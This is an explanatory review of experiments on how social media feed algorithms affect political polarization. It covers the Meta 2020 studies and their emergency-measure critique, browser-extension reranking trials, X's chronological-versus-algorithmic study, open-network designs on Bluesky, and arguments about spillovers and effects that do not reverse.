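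Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of news links and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was around 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of that gap, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

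A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures could have mattered. The algorithmic feed had 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If the measures had cut such content in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed unchanged, the gap without them would have been about 22% (0.59/0.76 ≈ 0.78). The drop began on 3 November, so it overlapped with only the last seven of the experiment's 13 weeks. The correction is therefore smaller, and the algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

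The 24% figure is an observational estimate that compares one period with another. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation could have affected their figure. A more direct test would compare the gap between the experiment's two groups before and after 3 November. If the emergency measures were responsible, the gap should have widened after that date.

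A December 2024 paper by the project's own team supports the idea that the measures were powerful. The team traced how posts spread across Facebook and found that views of widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, a drop they connected with the emergency measures. This evidence is also observational, and it suggests that some of the changes took effect before the start date of Bagchi and colleagues' estimate.

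*Science*, which had published the original paper, printed the criticism with an editorial. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors wanted to attach a more prominent caveat to the paper's conclusions. Guess and colleagues had already written that a different alternative to the usual ranking might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this doesn't answer their objection, because the usual ranking was what changed.

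The experiment measured the effect of replacing the feed that Facebook was running in late 2020. Its random assignment was sound, and the emergency measures did not undo it. The criticism weakens the case for applying the results to Facebook's algorithm in ordinary times. The finding on untrustworthy content is the most vulnerable to this criticism. The null result on polarization is also less certain than it looked, because Facebook's normal ranking might have been more divisive than the one in the experiment, and replacing it with a chronological feed could then have done more good. There is no such reason to doubt that people spend less time on a chronological feed.

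In the other two feed experiments, both groups still had an algorithmic feed, so the emergency measures presumably applied to everyone and the comparison between the groups remains fair. But these experiments measured the effect of removing reshares or like-minded posts from an unusually calm version of Facebook. The experiments on leaving the platform and on adverts finished around election day, before most of the period that Bagchi and colleagues examined.

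*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique, extends the complaint to the whole collaboration, because none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. It also objects that the academics relied on Meta's own classifiers, for instance to decide who was conservative, which makes the findings harder for others to replicate. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the academics registered their plans in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its algorithm. A company that knew researchers were studying it could therefore improve its algorithm until they had finished. The public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 emergency measures.

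### Independence by permission

The project had appointed Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, as an observer to look for problems of this kind. He observed about 350 online meetings and held 41 interviews with Meta researchers and members of the academic team. He concluded in *Science* that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that it had "independence by permission" and that other collaborations should not copy the model.

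Wagner explained his reasons in an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023). Meta paid for the study and kept the raw data on individual users. The academics could check code and watch over a shared screen as Meta's staff ran analyses, but they couldn't explore the data on their own computers. Some academics wanted to invent new kinds of feed that might reduce polarization, and Meta refused. The experiments therefore tested only changes such as removing posts or reordering them, which Facebook could make without new engineering.

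The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom and understood that they weren't available. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that Meta could have provided such data and that another team on the project was using a different version. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a lack of openness. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

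Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they had told Wagner that these were the least likely to find large effects, so the first headlines were good for the company. The recommendation has a possible innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse than the project's larger descriptive studies and easier to publish in a leading journal. The academics agreed to the order.

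Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) maintains that the outside researchers had full operational and intellectual independence. The safeguards address part of Wagner's complaint. Meta could not quietly drop an unwelcome outcome because the team had registered its analyses, and it could not soften the wording because the lead academics controlled the text. Under the original rules, Meta's executives were not supposed to see results until a few weeks before publication. Wagner saw the two sides argue openly about methods and the academics make the final choice.

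Readers can't tell from a registered plan which experiments Meta had already declined to run or which data nobody had mentioned. The plan also doesn't cover changes a company makes to its product during the study, as the emergency measures showed. The academics removed one conflict of interest by refusing payment, though several of them disclose research grants from Meta for other work. Researchers at poorer universities may be unable to follow their example and work for years without such support.

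The academics controlled the papers but not Meta's publicity about them. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, wrote that the studies added to evidence that the company's features "alone" do not cause harmful polarization. Tech Policy Press reports that the academics disagreed with Meta over this interpretation. Wagner thought it went beyond the findings and answered a claim that no serious scholar had made. But Stroud and Tucker had persuaded Meta not to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out.

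### Results from one election

The project's papers were still appearing in 2026, but all of its experiments took place in 2020. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can replicate them because the platforms no longer exist in the same form. Instagram, for example, made its feed much more algorithmic in 2021 in response to TikTok. The experiment on Instagram's feed therefore compared a chronological feed with a ranking that the company had largely abandoned by the time the paper came out. In a 2025 article, *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?*, Munger describes a tension between getting precise estimates and gaining knowledge that applies more widely.

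The experiments also began after most participants had been using Facebook for years. If the platform had already made them more partisan, three months on a different feed might not reverse it. Neil Malhotra, one of the lead authors, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that social media's role in increasing polarization may be overstated, but that the results don't rule out a role in creating it. Nyhan and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing people who had joined Facebook at different times, and found no difference in how they responded. But even the newest members had joined before the experiment, and Nyhan and colleagues recommend longer experiments and experiments on new users.

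## Experiments run without the platform's cooperation

A user's browser displays the posts that a platform chooses, so researchers can change what someone sees without access to the platform's servers, as long as that person agrees to install their software. They can also pay people to change a setting that the platform offers. The company has no say in the research question or the analysis, so these methods avoid the dependence that Wagner criticised in the Meta study. But researchers have to find and pay every participant themselves, and they can alter only part of the system.

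### Rearranging a feed in the browser

The usual tool is a browser extension, a small program that can read and change web pages. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how to build one. When a participant opens X, the page requests posts from X's servers. The extension intercepts the response before the page displays it and sends the text of the posts to the researchers' server. A language model there scores each post, for instance for hostility towards a political party. The server reorders the posts by these scores and sends them back for the page to display. Likes and replies still work because the posts are real. The extension can also record what participants see and do, and insert short survey questions between posts.

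Scoring posts takes time, and a slow feed may drive people away. If only the treatment group had to wait, researchers could mistake the effect of the delay for an effect of the new ranking. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* therefore sent the control group's posts to the server too, and the server returned them in their original order. It returned every feed after half a second, and participants in all groups waited about one to two seconds in total. The extension introduced the delay gradually over each person's first two weeks, so that a sudden slowdown wouldn't make people uninstall it. This keeps the comparison fair, but everyone in the experiment uses a slower site than usual.

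The time limit also restricts how thoroughly a model can analyze the posts. One of the Challenge's rankings used GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, to assess in advance posts that might be added to the feed. A smaller, faster model then selected which posts in the live feed to replace.

A harder problem is that the extension receives only the few dozen posts that the platform's algorithm ranked highest, out of all the posts it could have shown, and all of these may provoke strong reactions. Suppose 1% of the posts the platform could show a user are political posts that people in both parties would like. A thousand posts would include ten of them, but a random 50 would usually include none, and the platform's choice of 50 isn't random. Rearranging those 50 shows what would happen if the platform reordered its own selection, but changing which posts are selected might have a much larger effect.

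Moving posts down is therefore easier than moving them up. The extension can demote a post by holding it back until the participant has scrolled further, but to promote a kind of post the feed lacks, researchers have to get it from elsewhere. They can write posts, collect them from chosen public accounts or borrow them from other participants' feeds, though a borrowed post may make less sense to someone who doesn't know its author.

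The experiments that have used this method altered feeds only in desktop browsers, while most social media use happens on phones.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, all participants kept their ordinary feed for three days, and then the extension altered the treatment groups' feeds for seven. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. A third of the political posts that participants normally saw met this standard.

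Cutting hostile posts by 91% compared with the control group raised warmth towards the other party by 2.11 degrees. Increasing them by only 23% lowered warmth by 2.48 degrees. To increase exposure, the extension inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that matched the reader's politics.

Neither result is strong on its own. In each case, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3.5% of the time. But the two halves of the study had separate participants and control groups, and both results went in the predicted direction. If hostile posts had no effect, the probability of getting both would be about one in 3,000.

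The size of the effect is less certain. If warmth depended simply on the number of hostile posts people saw, a 23% increase should have had about a quarter of the effect of a 91% reduction, or roughly half a degree. The measured effect was nearly five times that, although its 95% interval, from 0.17 to 4.79 degrees, includes half a degree. The inserted posts may also have had more influence than usual because they favored the reader's side.

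Participants rated their emotions on a 100-point scale through the extension while they were scrolling. Seeing fewer hostile posts reduced anger by about 5 points and sadness by about 4, and seeing more raised both by similar amounts. A survey the day after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions, so these reactions probably faded quickly. The change in warmth was still present that day, but the study didn't follow participants after that.

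Engagement didn't change significantly, but the experiment was too small to give much reassurance to a company considering such a ranking. The repost rate was 0.46% among people who saw fewer hostile posts and 0.74% in their control group. A rate more than a third lower would worry a platform, yet the difference wasn't statistically significant in this sample.

About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the rest guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. This makes it less likely that people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

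The participants weren't typical users. The researchers accepted only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts, which excluded about a quarter of the people they screened. They also told participants to use X every day on a computer. The effect may well be smaller among people who rarely see politics.

### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* began as a competition for ideas. A panel of academics judged the entries, and the organisers chose three and added two rankings that used software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the study. A browser extension applied each participant's assigned ranking to Facebook, Reddit and X at once, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

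The table gives the results for each ranking, with polarization and users' experience measured in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarization | Quality of experience | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote bridging posts | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
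| Promote bridging posts and demote toxic ones | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenge stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative praising a Democrat | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
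| Add news | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

As planned, the researchers pooled the five rankings and tested ten main outcomes. Three changed significantly: polarization, the quality of people's experience, and time spent. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for opponents, or support for political violence. Knowledge of the news didn't improve either, even among people whose feeds contained more of it.

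The result for polarization is fragile. The estimated effect was 0.027 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.012. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least 0.034 standard deviations, so the estimate may well be too high. Polarization was also one of ten outcomes, and the result would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for all ten. All five rankings produced estimates in the same direction, which is encouraging, but they were compared with the same control group. If that group became more polarized by chance, all five would look better than they were.

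On the feeling thermometer alone, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, just short of statistical significance. The Challenge's researchers describe this as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but they measured only warmth towards the other party. About half of the Challenge's effect seems to have come from people feeling less warm towards their own party, so warmth towards the other party probably rose by less than one degree.

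The estimates for individual rankings are too imprecise to show which was best. Rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes made people's experience worse, perhaps because they inserted posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. People can also find it unpleasant to read negative news and posts that contradict their beliefs.

Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day (about 7%) and time on Reddit by 0.20 minutes (about 11%), while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes (about 11%). That outsiders could increase time on X suggests its own algorithm wasn't already keeping people there for as long as possible. The Challenge's researchers conclude that a ranking can be better for society without always being worse for business. But some people may instead have moved to X because their Facebook and Reddit feeds had become less appealing. Each participant had the same ranking on all three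 platforms, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Total time across the three fell slightly, but not significantly.

The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000, mostly to recruit participants. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis. Many people had been confused about when they would be paid, which may explain why so many removed the extension immediately. Only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025.

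People who left in the first week can't have biased the comparison between rankings, because everyone kept the ordinary feed for at least two weeks after joining. Later, the treatment and control groups answered surveys at similar rates. Dropout still makes the sample less typical, since people willing to keep a research extension for months may differ from other users.

The data cover about six months, but most participants had used the new rankings for only three to four months by the final survey, because the rankings started in September or October 2024. On Facebook, the rankings that added posts didn't start until late October.

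### Paying people to change a setting

X already let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues didn't need to alter anyone's feed. The survey company YouGov recruited active X users in the United States in July 2023, and the researchers paid them to keep a randomly assigned feed setting until the final survey.

About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed before the study, and the rest had been using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. Within each group, they moved some people to the other feed and compared them with those who stayed.

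Turning on the algorithm moved opinions to the right. Of the people who switched to it, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were also more common, at 40.9% against 33.4%. The effects seemed concentrated among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

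Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. A small sample doesn't explain this, because three times as many people took part in this half of the study as in the other. Switching the algorithm on had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations on the overall index of political views, so if switching it off had undone that effect, the estimate would have been near −0.12. The 95% interval for switching off runs from about −0.03 to 0.06.

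Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed more posts by conservative activists, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow such accounts. The researchers found that if these people had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never left it. Someone who switches the algorithm off therefore keeps much of the political content it introduced. This could also explain why the Meta experiment with a chronological feed found no change in attitudes.

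The evidence for this account is incomplete. Within each half of the study, participants were randomly assigned to switch feeds or stay, but they had chosen their original setting. Those who began on the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in X as a source of news. The contrast between the two halves remained after adjusting for such differences, but people who prefer a chronological feed might also respond differently to an algorithm for unmeasured reasons. A more direct test would switch the algorithm on for a random group and, some weeks later, switch it off for a random half of that group.

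The researchers also had to rely mostly on participants' word that they had kept to their setting. Among the minority who installed an extension that could check this, 89% had kept to it. People who had to change their setting were slightly more likely to drop out than those who didn't (22.7% against 20.9%), but further checks suggested that this difference did not drive the results.

### Why the results differ

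The three experiments produced different results for affective polarization. Piccardi and colleagues both raised and lowered it, the Challenge reduced it slightly, and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect. The designs differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Moving hostile posts | Five new rankings | X's algorithm on or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of treatment | 7 days | About 3 to 4 months by the final survey | About 7 weeks |
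| Feeds affected | X on a computer | Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer | X on any device |
| People at the start | 1,662 enrolled | 17,095 installed the extension | 6,043 completed the first survey |
| People in the final survey | 1,256 | 3,739 | 4,965 |
| Evidence that people received the treatment | Extension records | Extension records | Mostly participants' own reports |

The treatment probably matters most. Demoting hostile posts removed nearly all of the content the researchers thought was causing the problem. Switching on X's algorithm was much less targeted. It changed most of the feed, but the share of political posts rose only from 46.5% to 50.2%.

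Exposure also differed. Participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, though half of them used it for less than 20. Participants in the Challenge spent about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms combined, counting only computer use. The Challenge also accepted people who did as little as 30% of their social media use on a computer, and their phones still showed the ordinary feeds. If the effect is proportional to exposure, someone who does half her reading on a phone will show only half the effect.

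Timing may have had the opposite effect. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after a week of concentrated treatment, when a temporary reaction would be easiest to detect. The Challenge found its smaller effect after months, so that result is better evidence of what a permanent change would do.

These results may disagree less than they seem to. In the Challenge, the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties had a standard deviation of 35 degrees. The 2.11 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found is about 0.06 standard deviations, assuming that people's feelings towards their own party stayed the same. The results of Gauthier and colleagues imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03 for the effect of switching the algorithm on, which includes the Challenge's 0.027 but not 0.06. The comparison is rough because Gauthier and colleagues combined affective polarization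 with partisanship in one measure.

The outcomes an experiment measures also affect whether it seems to find that algorithms influence politics. Gauthier and colleagues would have reported no political effect if they had asked only about the parties, but they also asked about policy priorities and recent events, on which opinions may be less settled.

The experiments also ran at different times. Gauthier and colleagues ran theirs before the 2024 election campaign, and the other two took place during it. X can change its algorithm at any time without telling researchers, so even two experiments on the same platform may have tested different systems. The cleanest way to compare treatments is to assign them at random within one group of people, as the Challenge did with its five rankings.

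### Automated accounts and simulated feeds

Researchers do not need participants if they only want to know what a recommender shows people. They can run an audit with automated accounts, in which they randomly assign accounts to scripts that operate them and record the recommendations. For instance, one script might make 100 new accounts watch only conservative videos while another makes 100 new accounts watch a mixture. If the accounts are otherwise identical, a consistent difference in recommendations must come from the difference in viewing.

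An audit that uses scripted accounts can't show how a recommendation affects anyone's opinions. A scripted account also has no friends and no long history on the service, and it reacts only as its author programmed it to, so its feed may not resemble a real person's. The platform may delete the accounts, particularly if they break its terms of service.

Real accounts can give a more realistic picture. Like Milli and colleagues on Twitter, Gauthier and colleagues compared the same person's chronological and algorithmic feeds. They paid some participants extra to run an extension that collected the first 100 posts from each feed. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the algorithmic ones. The average post had 2,781 likes in the chronological feeds and 13,212 in the algorithmic ones.

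Automated accounts that post raise a different problem, because they can affect people who never agreed to take part. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Limits*, cite an unauthorised experiment that put undisclosed AI-written comments into a Reddit forum.

A simulated interface avoids this by keeping the experiment off the platform. The simplest version shows people screenshots of posts in a survey. More elaborate ones imitate a whole social network, with a feed where participants can scroll, like and comment. Researchers can show everyone the same posts and vary only the feature under test, which removes a lot of random variation and makes small effects easier to detect.

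The weakness of a simulation is that participants' friends aren't there, so a comment can't start an argument or damage anyone's reputation, and participants know that researchers are watching. A simulation can still be a useful first step. Before the experiment on X, a laboratory study applied the same eight categories of hostile content to a fixed feed and reduced polarization there. The Challenge's researchers describe the laboratory evidence as a whole as inconclusive and warn that it may not apply to real platforms.

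Some simulations also replace the participants with language models that act as users. These can run at any scale, but the results depend on whether the models behave as people would, which the simulation can't establish.

Mao and colleagues use an extension that replaces the text, images and comments of chosen Reddit posts with versions made for the study. They can therefore show two groups posts that differ by a single word, while the rest of the page comes from Reddit. Participants can vote and comment as usual, but the extension stores these actions for the researchers instead of sending them to Reddit, so other users aren't affected.

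In a test with 219 people, participants rated altered pages about as natural as unaltered ones, even when the researchers had warned them that posts might be altered. The test could rule out only differences of half a standard deviation or more, a loose standard. Also, one of the two genuine posts had been deleted by its author, so people in the unaltered group saw a page with its main text missing. This could have made the genuine page look strange and the altered one look natural by comparison.

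### Running the feed on an open network

Bluesky, a social network that resembles X, lets anyone read its public stream of posts, write a program that selects and ranks them, and offer the result as a feed. Users can subscribe to as many feeds as they like and switch between them in the app. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that this allows a new kind of experiment, in which researchers run the recommender and assign users to different versions of it.

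Researchers who run their own feed avoid several of the limits of browser extensions. They can choose from all public posts, not just the few dozen that a platform has already selected. They don't have to intercept and rearrange another system's feed while the user waits, and their feed works on phones. They also know exactly what their algorithm did and can publish its code for others to reuse, though nobody can recreate the same users and events.

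Researchers can also replace the app itself. Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe a way to test warning labels on misinformation, though they have not run the experiment. A program would read Bluesky's public stream and label suspect posts. A modified Bluesky app would show the labels to a random half of participants and record which posts each participant saw and how long they spent on each one.

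The design also shows how ethical safeguards can make an experiment less realistic. To avoid spreading misinformation, the app would only simulate reposting a false story. Because people outside the study hadn't consented, the app would also hide participants' new posts from them, and a participant might notice that her friends had stopped replying.

Researchers also have more work to do on an open platform. Anyone can copy Bluesky's code, but those who distribute a modified app have to replace the company's branding, privacy documents and error-reporting systems, then keep the new version running throughout the study.

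It can also be hard to recruit participants and keep them in the experimental feed. Researchers can wait for Bluesky users to discover the feed, which may take a long time, or recruit people elsewhere, who then have to open an account on a network where they know nobody. Subscribers can return to their usual feeds whenever they like. If people do only a third of their reading in the experimental feed, and its effect is proportional to use, the average effect falls to a third and the experiment needs nine times as many participants to detect it.

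Condom-Tibau and colleagues compare the main designs on nine properties and find that none does well on all of them. The table covers four of these properties. For comparison, it includes experiments run with a platform's cooperation, and it treats paying people to change a setting as a separate design.

| Design | Control | Realism | Scale | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment run with the platform | High, within what the company will allow | High | Tens of thousands of volunteers, or millions of users if the company doesn't ask for consent | Low |
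| Browser extension | Medium, because researchers can reorder or add posts but see little of the platform's inventory | Fairly high, with real accounts but only on computers | Hundreds to thousands of people | Medium, because a change to the site can break the extension |
| Payment to change a setting | Low, because researchers can test only the options on offer | High | Thousands of people | Medium, because the platform can change or remove the setting |
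| Automated accounts | High over the accounts' behaviour, but none over the algorithm | Real recommender, artificial users | Many accounts, but no people | Medium, because the platform can delete the accounts |
| Simulated interface | High | Low | As many people as researchers can afford to recruit | High |
| Open network | High over the parts that researchers run, but none over the rest | High for people who already use the network | Limited by the network's size and by how many users opt in | Medium, because researchers need no special permission but must follow the network's rules |

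## Whether experiments on individuals can show effects on society

Most experiments on feeds and politics assign people one at a time, while everyone else on the platform keeps the ordinary feed. Many have found little or no effect on political attitudes. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, a paper they revised in 2026, argue that such results can't show that social media leaves society unaffected. Their argument has four premises:

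1. The outcomes that worry people, such as polarization and the spread of misinformation, are collective. They arise from how people interact.
2. Leaving a platform may not undo what years of using it have done.
3. Feedback makes effects grow, shrink or reverse over time.
4. A participant's friends keep the ordinary feed and pass on what it shows them, which dilutes the treatment.

They conclude that a null result may reflect the design of the experiment rather than the absence of an effect. They expect the bias mostly to shrink estimates towards zero, but accept that an experiment can also overestimate an effect.

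### Votes that came through friends

Their main example of a collective effect comes from the 2010 congressional elections in the United States. On election day, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message encouraging them to vote, with the faces of friends who said they had voted. About 613,000 randomly chosen users saw no message. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012), Bond, Fariss and colleagues matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who got the message, which the researchers scaled up to about 60,000 extra votes.

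That comparison misses any effect through friends, because nearly all the friends of both groups got the message. Bond and colleagues therefore compared the friends of people who got the message with the friends of people who didn't. Each close friend who got it raised a user's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points, while other friends made no detectable difference. Users had about ten close friends on average, and the researchers estimated that influence from close friends produced another 280,000 votes, bringing the total to more than five times the direct effect.

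Both figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for the direct effect runs from about 9,000 to 111,000 votes, and the effect per close friend was only slightly above the 0.174 points that chance could easily produce. Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) estimated that the message produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through friends, making the total three times the direct effect. Together, the two experiments make it likely that the message had more effect through friends than directly, but they don't establish a reliable ratio of total to direct votes.

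The example also shows that researchers can detect some collective effects even when they assign users individually, as Facebook did in both elections. They could do so because they had voting records for the participants' friends. In the 2020 experiments on Facebook's feed, researchers surveyed only the participants, so they could not detect a change in the attitudes of friends outside the study.

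Some collective outcomes, such as a country's average warmth towards the other party, are averages of individual feelings, so researchers can measure them by surveying individuals. The difficulty is that each person's feelings may depend on other people's feeds. In an election, by contrast, a small change in votes can decide who governs. The 340,000 extra votes in 2010 were only 0.14% of the voting-age population, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

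### Effects that leaving does not undo

Many experiments take something away from people who have used a platform for years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. They would remain almost as fluent as before, but that would not show that the app had taught them little. This is an example of hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history, so removing a cause may not reverse its effect.

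A short withdrawal experiment can't distinguish a large effect that fades slowly from a small one that fades quickly. Suppose ten years on a platform make someone 10 degrees colder towards the other party, and half of that would wear off within five years of leaving. After six weeks away, she would have recovered only about 0.16 degrees. An experiment would find the same recovery if the platform had made her only 0.32 degrees colder and half of that wore off in six weeks.

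In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on moved opinions but switching it off did not move them back, which fits this account. Taking people off a platform can also exaggerate an effect. If they feel relieved at first but the relief fades as they get used to life without it, a six-week study will overstate the lasting benefit.

Hysteresis mainly limits what an experiment can show about the past. A government deciding whether to change the feeds of existing users needs to know how the change would affect those users now. If earlier effects are irreversible, an estimate of a small effect may correctly predict that the change will achieve little for them. It would be much less informative about people who have yet to join.

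### Effects that change direction

Smokers who quit for two weeks tend to become irritable and gain weight. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a trial of that length would make smoking look like a safe way to stay calm and slim, because the health benefits of quitting take much longer to appear. The short trial would give an estimate with the wrong sign, so feedback does not always push estimates towards zero.

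The effect of a chronological feed may grow over time. Before seeing the results of the 2020 experiments, Dean Eckles, a former Facebook researcher, predicted that a chronological feed would reduce time on Facebook by 8%, but it reduced it by 21%. In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, Eckles (2023) suggests that people who logged in less also posted less, got fewer likes and comments, and so had less reason to return. If he is right, a shorter experiment would have found a smaller effect. But Pinterest's notification badges lost most of their effect over a year, so a longer test can also find a smaller effect.

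### How other people's feeds change the result

Interference from friends can bias an experiment's estimate in either direction. Let d be the effect on a person of changing her own feed, and s the effect on her of changing everyone else's feeds. An experiment on a few scattered users measures d, whereas changing the whole platform has an effect of d + s. The experiment underestimates the full effect if d and s have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, it may overestimate the full effect or get its direction wrong.

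Suppose a student who quits an app alone loses 3 points of well-being because she misses her friends' plans, but would gain 5 points from her friends quitting too. An experiment on individuals would find that quitting is harmful, even though everyone would be 2 points better off if they all quit. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports a similar reversal in experiments with college students. The standard measure suggested that social media was worth a lot to its users, but a measure that included its effects on non-users gave a negative value, partly because people fear missing out.

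Experiments on misinformation can suggest a larger effect on society than an intervention would have in practice. X's community notes, which are user-written fact-checks attached to misleading posts, had a fairly large effect in experiments. In principle, the effect could multiply as a post spreads. If each share leads to 0.9 further shares on average, a post gets 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, shares in total. Cutting 0.9 by a tenth to 0.81 would reduce the total to about 5.3. But if the note arrives after eight of the ten shares, it can prevent at most two.

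Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a model of how posts spread, fitted to data from the 2020 election, that predicted notes would barely reduce exposure. Influential accounts can spread a false post widely before it gets a note, and many false posts never get one. A later observational study found that notes were too slow to reduce engagement with misinformation significantly.

### How large a hidden effect could be

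Dilution and slow reversal can hide a large effect, but a platform with no effect would also produce null results. The objection therefore shows that the experiments don't rule out a large effect, but other evidence is needed to determine how likely one is.

In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, a former economist at Facebook and Twitter, reads the Meta experiments as showing that they changed affective polarization by less than 0.03 standard deviations. Over 40 years, it rose by 1.1 standard deviations across the United States. The experiments changed one platform for a short time, did not change it for participants' friends, and took place after Facebook had already cut partisan content. Allowing for these limits, he guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what the experiments would measure.

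At those multiples, an effect of 0.03 would become 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, or between a quarter and just over half of the national rise. Cunningham goes further and considers the results compatible with social media having caused the whole rise. He still doubts that social media caused most of it, partly because polarization began rising long before social media. Much of the growth since 2014 was also among people without internet access, and partisan talk spreads through cable television and radio too. These reasons don't depend on the experiments, and they are better evidence about the total effect than a null result from a few weeks on a different feed.

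### What creators learn from the ranking

Ranking may also affect society by changing what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes ranking as a selection environment, in which some messages are rewarded and posters learn which messages spread. If politicians learn that insults get attention and post more of them, everyone's feed has more insults to draw on. A test on readers can't detect this, because the treatment and control groups both read posts from the same politicians.

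*The Economics of Social Media* (Aridor, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2024) reviews several experiments showing that creators respond to feedback. On Facebook, doubling the likes and comments that people received led them to write 7% more posts. On a Chinese video platform, creators who saw nudges from other users produced 13% more on the first day. Such effects typically last less than a week. The review also cites evidence that people's posts become more like the ones that were rewarded.

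Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, argue that users quickly learn to share attention-grabbing content because it earns likes, whether or not it is true. They propose giving users an incentive to share accurate information as well. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an observational study that found a 23% rise in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed part of it to the positive feedback that uncivil tweets received. The effect of that feedback is hard to isolate because politics outside Twitter may also have become less civil over the same period.

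The experiments therefore support the mechanism, but they are too short to show how far ranking has changed the supply of political posts over a decade. They also give little support for assuming a large multiplier. When the researchers in the Chinese experiment modelled the effect of nudged creators on other creators, the estimated total rose by only 8%. But friends multiplied the effect of Facebook's voting message several times over, so a multiplier from one setting can't safely be applied to another.

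### Why individual effects still matter

For some decisions, the effect on one person is what matters. Someone who takes a month off social media does so while everyone else still uses it, just like the participants in an experiment. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept this, and they also accept that some results scale up fairly predictably. If a new ranking reduces the violent content in one person's feed, applying it to everyone should reduce the reach of violent content on the platform.

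EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Spillovers* notes that spillovers complicate causal claims in any study, whether or not it randomises. People who rarely use social media live among people who use it constantly, so an observational comparison of light and heavy users also misses effects of social media that both groups share. It must deal with confounding as well.

Some natural experiments do better on both counts. Facebook opened to different colleges at different times, and researchers have used the staggered launch to study its effect on students' mental health. Each campus got Facebook all at once, so comparing campuses includes much of the effect that students had on one another. The comparison also measures the effect of gaining access to social media rather than temporarily giving it up. But the estimate is right only if the order in which colleges got Facebook was unrelated to other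 changes in their students' mental health.

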